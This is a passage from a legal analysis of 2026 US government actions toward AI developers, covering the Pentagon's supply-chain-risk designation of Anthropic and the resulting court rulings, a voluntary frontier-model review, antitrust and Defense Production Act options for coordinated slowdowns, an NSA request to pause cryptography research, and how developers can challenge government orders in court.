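The record further weakened the government's position. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it and that the company cannot access the model afterward. The government did not rebut this evidence, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with future models. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

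The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, did it instead.

On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and cut it off from federal work without warning. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. That court held that the Pentagon must let a company respond before labeling it a Chinese military company, unless the Pentagon shows a particular need for haste. With a warning, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access.

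Anthropic argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that the company had not shown that he lacked constitutional authority over the agencies he supervises. She still stopped agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied the company due process. A president may therefore have more room to direct the government's own purchases than Truman had to direct private steel mills.

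### Whether it was only a contract dispute

The government responded to the First Amendment claim mainly by arguing that the case involved no speech. The Pentagon wanted a contract term and Anthropic refused it. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused in silence. Thayer (2026) defended this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

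This argument is serious because the government could hardly choose its suppliers if a company could turn every lost contract into a free speech case by talking to reporters. Courts therefore usually balance a contractor's speech rights against the government's interests as a customer, a test the Supreme Court developed for public employees and extended to contractors in 1996. Lin thought the test did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, though she would have ruled the same way under it. The government's orders reached agencies with no military role and private deals unrelated to defense.

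On motive, Lin pointed out that the usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal.

Lin also noted the government's later claim that Anthropic might alter a model whatever the contract said, and took it as a concession that signing would not have protected the company. That inference is debatable, since Hegseth had offered on February 24 to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. But the offer weakens the government's case in another way, because a signature would not stop a real saboteur.

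### The ruling in Washington

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the Act covers. He treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

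The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently. The 2018 Act does not require an adversary, and it covers a person who may "manipulate" a product's function as well as one who sabotages it. A developer whose principles might shape how its next model behaves fits that wording better than section 3252's. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary at key points, although Congress's own words suggest it was worried about different threats. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a risk.

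The wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from what it said, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Both courts considered the same negotiations and posts, but they reviewed different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a formal exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks like a customer's decision. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott, which look much more like punishment.

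On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was pending in November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

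The Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal from the March injunction at both sides' request, pending the ruling in Washington. The August judgment has largely overtaken that appeal, and the government must appeal the judgment itself to get it overturned.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own purchases under the 2018 Act, but it can't enforce Hegseth's boycott. Its lawyers kept defending both designations, though not the boycott, even while other officials sought Anthropic's help. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaboration on Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Pentagon's National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos around the same time.

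### The 30-day review

Trump's June order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary program for developers. It cites no particular statute, and a purely voluntary program has little need for one. The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the classified test of cyber abilities and the 30-day review. A developer may ask whether its unfinished model is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

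The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be before the public launch. For example, a developer that plans to release a model to partners on March 1, 2027, would give the government access as early as January 30.

The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing models. That statement applies only to that section, and another provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order did not stop Commerce from sending its is-informed letter to Anthropic ten days later.

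### Why critics call it licensing

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* describes the result as a de facto licensing system. A developer may decline the review, but it knows that Commerce can restrict a model within hours of a launch. One condition for lifting the June restriction was working with the government on release standards for future models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

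Defenders of the framework can answer that the short delay it causes lets the government fix vulnerable systems before hackers get a stronger tool. The June letter is also weak evidence that officials punish refusal, because Anthropic could not have declined to join a framework that did not yet exist. If a company refused to join and then released its model unhindered, that would be good evidence that participation is voluntary.

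An informal review can be worse for a developer than a license in one respect. A licensing law would normally give the developer published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce. A developer told to wait another two weeks has nobody to appeal to and must either wait or risk going ahead.

### The September accord

On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented both as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

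An accord needs no statutory basis to the extent that companies consent to it, but it gives the government no new power to enforce their promises. Biden took the same route in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The Federal Trade Commission can still pursue a company that publicly promises to test its models and then quietly doesn't, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. An agency can also write a promise into a contract, so that breaking it is a breach of contract.

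Accords also carry an antitrust risk for the companies. A company's promise to the government to test its own models raises little difficulty, but rivals that promise one another to train more slowly or hold back products are limiting competition, and White House approval would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of their program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials who "winked at" the program could not make it legal, because Congress had specified how to get immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure.

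### Section 708 and a coordinated slowdown

Competitors cannot justify an agreement to limit competition on the ground that it protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. Courts would reject the same defense from labs that agreed among themselves to delay stronger models.

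Section 708 of the DPA is a way around this. It lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" to help provide for the national defense and gives them a defense to antitrust suits if they follow it. The companies can't start the process alone:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense.
2. That official consults the attorney general and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, then invites the companies to meet. Officials run the meetings and keep a full transcript.
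3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
4. The attorney general finds that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without one would not achieve it either.
5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government monitors it.

The Maritime Administration has long used section 708 for agreements with shipping companies that promise vessels to the military in a crisis. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for an agreement that let makers and distributors of masks and other medical supplies share information and plan deliveries. Trump delegated the power to make the agreement in late March 2020, and it took effect in mid-August.

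Each of these agreements was meant to provide more of something, whereas a slowdown would delay new models. Even so, section 708 fits a slowdown better than the allocation power does. It covers agreements that help provide for the national defense, without mentioning materials or facilities, and the DPA counts protecting critical infrastructure as defense. If new models could break into power grids faster than operators could repair them, a president could plausibly find that a joint delay would help the national defense.

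The attorney general's finding would be harder to make because developers might get much of the benefit from shared testing or earlier warnings to grid operators, both of which restrict competition less than a limit on training. An agreement would need terms that match its purpose. For example, companies could agree to hold back models that exceed a set level of hacking ability until operators had patched the flaws those models found. A general promise to train more slowly would be much harder to justify.

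A section 708 agreement would also bind only the labs that chose to join, and Chinese developers would be outside it altogether. The antitrust defense covers federal and state law but not European competition law, so labs that sell in Europe would need separate advice. Labs could use this route to adopt voluntary limits of the kind OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, but only if the president chose to begin an agreement. The section is permanent, so the option would survive even if the rest of the DPA lapsed in December.

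### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may try to persuade companies and may criticize them harshly, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance and banking regulator, was investigating insurance policies that the NRA endorsed. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to cut back that business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

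The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the power the official holds, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Judge Lin cited *Vullo* against the Pentagon because the Supreme Court had rejected in that case the argument that officials who target business relationships are regulating only conduct.

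Government pressure can be unconstitutional even when the agency applying it has no formal power to punish. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them afterwards. The Supreme Court called this informal censorship and held it unconstitutional.

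### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported that in early December 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses that their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

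Hegseth's February ultimatum is a useful comparison.

| What courts look at | Hegseth's ultimatum | The NSA's request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A demand with a deadline | Reportedly a request |
| Power over the company | The secretary could blacklist a supplier | The agency licenses nobody, but its director decides which models are "covered", and it belongs to the Pentagon |
| Whether the company felt threatened | Anthropic refused, then sued over the punishment | The companies tightened access but announced no pause |
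| Mention of consequences | Two specific threats | None reported |

On these facts the request looks like persuasion. The strongest argument that it was coercion is its timing. By December both companies had seen the government blacklist Anthropic over a refused contract term and restrict its models by letter. A company might take even a polite request from an agency inside the same department as a threat. But a court would probably want evidence connecting the request to those earlier actions, such as a remark about future contracts or export licenses. Without that requirement, any request from a powerful agency would be unconstitutional, and officials could never ask a company to keep a dangerous discovery quiet.

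The companies would also have to show that the request concerned speech. Publishing a mathematical result is speech, and the encryption cases of the 1990s help support that claim. Running thousands of AI agents to search for flaws in a cipher looks more like conduct, at least until someone wants to publish what the agents find. *Bantam Books* is a closer precedent than *Vullo* for a complaint about pressure not to publish, because *Vullo* was about officials punishing views they disliked, while the NSA's worry is that the information itself is dangerous.

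An outside researcher who lost access to the findings would struggle to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed pressure from federal officials for the removal of their posts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. A researcher would face a similar problem because OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to guard a method of breaking codes.

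The NSA has tried this approach before. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineers' association, warning that papers on cryptography might break export law. The letter alarmed researchers, although the agency said the employee had acted privately. By 1981 an advisory group had recommended that authors voluntarily submit papers to the agency before publication, and some did. The arrangement lasted for years without a court ruling, partly because authors who disagreed with the agency could publish anyway.

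If the NSA wanted to insist, it would have few options. A secrecy order would work only if a company applied for a patent. Commerce could require a license before a company shared code-breaking technology with foreigners, including its own foreign staff, but those rules would usually stop applying once the material was published. OpenAI and Anthropic could each accept the agency's request for their own reasons, but an agreement between them to pause, and so stop competing in a field of research, would raise the antitrust problem that section 708 exists to solve.

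## Going to court against an order

OpenAI and Anthropic could decline the NSA's request without breaking any law. A developer that receives a binding order must decide, sometimes within hours, whether to obey it, obey it while suing, or refuse and wait for the government to act. The best choice depends heavily on the statute because penalties differ so much from one statute to another.

### Obeying, suing or refusing

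| | DPA | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum criminal penalty for a willful violation | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1 million, 20 years in prison for an individual, or both | Same as IEEPA, plus forfeiture of property tied to some offenses |
| Maximum civil fine per violation | None under Title I or section 705 | $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |
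| Other consequences | A court order to comply, which the government can get without posting a bond | After a conviction, up to ten years without export privileges | Loss of licenses and export rights, even without a conviction |

The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the maximum civil penalties. The OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that they did not rise that year because a lapse in federal funding left the government without the price data it needed.

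If a developer refused a rated order under the DPA, the government could ask a federal judge to enforce it, and the developer could argue that the order exceeded the statute. The developer would be in contempt only if it lost and still refused to comply. Refusing is therefore one way to get a ruling, but the developer's executives would risk prosecution. They could be prosecuted even after the DPA lapsed, because the U.S. Code preserves cases over violations before a lapse.

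Refusing an export order is much more dangerous. If Commerce counted each of 10,000 foreign accounts as a violation, the maximum civil fines would come to about $3.7 billion. Commerce must offer a hearing before imposing them, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, but it may not have to prove bad intent. In 2017 it charged FedEx with 53 violations, alleging that the courier's software missed blacklisted recipients unless their names matched the list exactly. FedEx settled, then sued over Commerce's position that a company can be liable without knowing it is helping to break the law. The D.C. Circuit (2022) ruled for Commerce. A developer's honest belief that an export order is invalid may therefore be no defense to a civil fine if the order turns out to be valid.

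Most companies would probably comply under protest, which means obeying while stating in writing that the order is unlawful. Rozenshtein reports Bullock's view that this is the most likely response to a DPA order, and that a request for a temporary restraining order would immediately follow. A company that obeys keeps its right to sue, but it can give up that right in a settlement. FedEx paid $370,000 and $500,000 in its two settlements with Commerce and waived judicial review of both. A developer that negotiates its way out of an order, as Anthropic did in June, should check whether the agreement includes such a waiver.

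### Who can sue

A challenger must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the order caused and that a court can remedy.

| Challenger | Injury it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lost sales or the cost of complying | Usually none, though it may not want to antagonize the government |
| Customer | Loss of a service it had a right to use | Showing that the government, not the developer, cut it off |
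| Employee | Loss of work or pay because of nationality | The employer may move the person to other work at the same pay |
| State | Harm to its own budget, services or laws | It cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents |

Legion's June complaint tried to overcome the difficulty a customer faces in challenging an order. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex. It also argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and cut off access only under threat of enforcement, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. This is a stronger claim than the one social media users made in *Murthy*, because the platforms might have removed those users' posts under their own policies.

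A customer with no foreign staff would have a harder time establishing standing. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so the government could blame the customer's loss of access on the company's lack of identity checks. The customer could cite *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the census case, in which the Supreme Court let states sue over a harm that depended on other people's predictable reactions to the government's action. Anthropic's shutdown was predictable if the company had no way to tell its American users from its foreign ones.

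States have sued successfully over their own losses. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, Missouri had standing because canceling student debt would have cost a loan company the state had created about $44 million a year in fees. A state university that paid for access to a model could make a similar claim. So could a state whose AI law conflicted with a federal order, much as California is defending its authority in the Sable litigation. Campaign groups that only oppose an order generally cannot sue.

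### Which claims a court will hear

Companies usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the statute, breaks the agency's own rules or lacks a reasoned explanation. Agency actions under IEEPA are not exempt from the Act, and Xiaomi and the Tornado Cash users both relied on it.

The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* exempts DPA regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements on agency procedure but does not mention that Act's sections on judicial review. Until 1992 the exemption covered almost everything officials did under the DPA, so the narrower wording suggests that Congress left judicial review available. A developer could therefore probably sue under the Act over a DPA order from the commerce secretary. It could not do so over an order from the president, who is not an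 "agency" under the Act (*Franklin v. Massachusetts*, 1992), but it could still sue the officials who carried out the order, as the steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer.

ECRA's exemption is much broader and covers the sections on judicial review as well as procedure, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory power (an *ultra vires* claim). But it must show that Congress has not expressly barred all review, that it has no other route to court, and that the agency plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. It is not enough that the agency made an ordinary mistake in reading the law. The D.C. Circuit has called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the Supreme Court endorsed a similarly strict test in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

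The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard the test is to meet. Commerce had put a Chinese spinning mill on its Entity List over forced labor in Xinjiang. The mill argued that Congress had told Commerce to list companies over threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights abuses. The court relied on another part of ECRA, which lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" that no law prohibits. It also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy.

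This standard greatly weakens the case against the June order. *Loper Bright* would probably not help the developer, because it relied on the judicial review provisions that ECRA excludes. Lutnick stretched the rule on named countries, but that might not count, because the *Changji* court doubted that breaking an agency's own regulations is enough. That court also gave no weight to a pending bill on the disputed power, which weakens any argument the developer bases on the Remote Access Security Act.

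Anthropic's best argument would have been that Lutnick ignored section 4817's identification process, because Congress wrote that requirement into the statute. It could also have objected if government lawyers switched to the "any other action" clause, which Lutnick had not cited. But Anthropic could have lost even if it persuaded a judge that Commerce had misread the law.

Courts can usually hear constitutional claims even when a statute limits other review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a fired CIA employee pursue constitutional claims although a statute barred other review of the firing. FedEx also got a ruling on its due process claim, but lost because the trial judge required only a rational basis for Commerce's rule.

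The government may also rely on evidence that the challenger never sees. IEEPA lets officials show classified material to a judge privately. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned wind farm company the unclassified evidence against it and let the company respond. The Ninth Circuit held in *Al Haramain* that Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. The government also does not publish is-informed letters, as Just Security notes, so a customer may have to challenge an order it has never read.

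### How long a case takes

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days. It usually lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. A preliminary injunction lasts until the judge decides the case. To get one, the company must show that it will probably win, that it faces harm a later ruling could not repair, and that an injunction is fair to both sides and in the public interest.

| Case | Lawsuit filed | Trial court's first major ruling | Latest or final ruling |
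|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 1952 | Injunction, April 29, 1952 | Supreme Court, June 2, 1952 |
| FedEx | June 24, 2019 | Dismissal, 2020 | D.C. Circuit, July 8, 2022 |
| Tariffs (*V.O.S. Selections*) | April 2025 | Ruling for importers, May 2025 | Supreme Court, February 20, 2026 |
| Anthropic in San Francisco | March 9, 2026 | Injunction, March 26, 2026 | Judgment, August 27, 2026 |
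| Legion | June 23, 2026 | None | None; order withdrawn June 30, 2026 |

Legion argued that it would suffer irreparable harm because "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", according to The Next Web. That is plausible in a market where a new model can be out of date within months. But a company that wins an early ruling may still have to wait for relief, as the importers in the tariff case did.

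### What a winning company gets

Federal district judges used to block government policies for the whole country. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that district judges probably lack that power and should give only the relief that the people suing need.

Who sues over an AI order therefore matters. If Legion had won an injunction, the judge could have stopped Commerce from punishing Anthropic for serving Legion's Canadian developers, but a design firm in Toronto would still have been cut off. If Anthropic had sued and won, full relief for the company would have covered all its foreign customers. Customers could also bring a class action. *CASA* left open whether judges may still cancel an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that remedy would not help in an ECRA case.

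Getting money back takes longer. On April 17, 2026, eight weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, the trade court ordered the government to refund the IEEPA tariffs. The government appealed, and for a time tried to keep the head of customs from having to testify about when the refunds would come (International Trade Insights (2026)). A developer could seek a refund for unlawful license fees it had paid, but not for sales it lost by obeying an unlawful order.

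To seek compensation for a taking, the developer would have to argue in the Court of Federal Claims that Congress had authorized the order, perhaps after arguing the opposite in district court. It generally could not pursue both cases at once, because a federal statute bars the claims court from hearing a claim while another suit based on the same facts is pending.

Customers who lose service may be unable to recover anything. Section 707 of the DPA would protect a developer that cut off a hospital to fill a rated order, because the U.S. Code extends the immunity to acts resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance. But it might not cover a developer that cut off more customers than it had to. A developer that acted only on a threat would have to rely on *Eastern Air Lines*, where the court excused a manufacturer for following informal requests. ECRA's sections on penalties and procedure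 contain no protection like the DPA's or IEEPA's, so after the June letter Anthropic would have had to rely on its contracts and on the general rule that excuses a party from performing when the government forbids it.

### When the government withdraws the order

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so withdrawing an order usually makes a request to block it moot, meaning there is nothing left for the judge to stop. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice* (2022), the Fourth Circuit dismissed a challenge to West Virginia's COVID-19 restrictions because the governor had canceled them and there was no reasonable chance they would return. The D.C. Circuit (2025) dismissed an appeal about citizenship for noncitizen service members after the Pentagon lost in the trial court and dropped its policy. In January 2026 a judge dismissed a student's suit after the government restored the student's visa status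 and indicated it had no plans to repeat the terminations, according to *Visa Suit Tossed After DHS Restored Students' Status* (Clough, 2026).

A case can continue if the government might do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken an American off the No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information they then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case was still live, because the promise did not rule out relisting him for the same reasons. Anthropic would have had a good argument of this kind in July, because Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose the license requirement.

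Courts also make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that the order is too short-lived for a court to review and the same challenger can reasonably expect to face it again. The June order lasted eighteen days, which easily meets the first condition. But according to a Federal Circuit opinion on FindLaw, a company that can make the same arguments against a newer order may not qualify. If Commerce replaced its letter with a revised one, the developer would probably have to challenge the replacement.

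The government can also erase a defeat in the lower court by withdrawing the order during the appeal. When a case becomes moot on appeal, the appeals court often cancels the lower court's decision, as the D.C. Circuit (2007) did in a dispute between a gun maker and the State Department. Under *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994), however, a losing party that causes the mootness is not normally entitled to have the decision canceled, so the developer should argue that the government withdrew the order to escape the ruling.

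### Mistakes on each side

Officials often announce a result and write the reasons later. The dates on the documents show this, as with the memo supporting Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. A quick exemption, such as Lutnick's for Anthropic's foreign employees, can be another sign of poor preparation. Government lawyers can also claim too much. In 1952 one told the judge in the steel case that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power. The judge ruled against the government days later, and Truman had to distance himself from the argument.

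Challengers sometimes choose the wrong court, as the toy company in the tariff case did, or the wrong kind of claim. A complaint against an export order is weak if it relies mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies can also undermine their own evidence. If a developer tells a judge that an order threatens its survival but tells investors that sales will barely change, government lawyers will quote the investor call.
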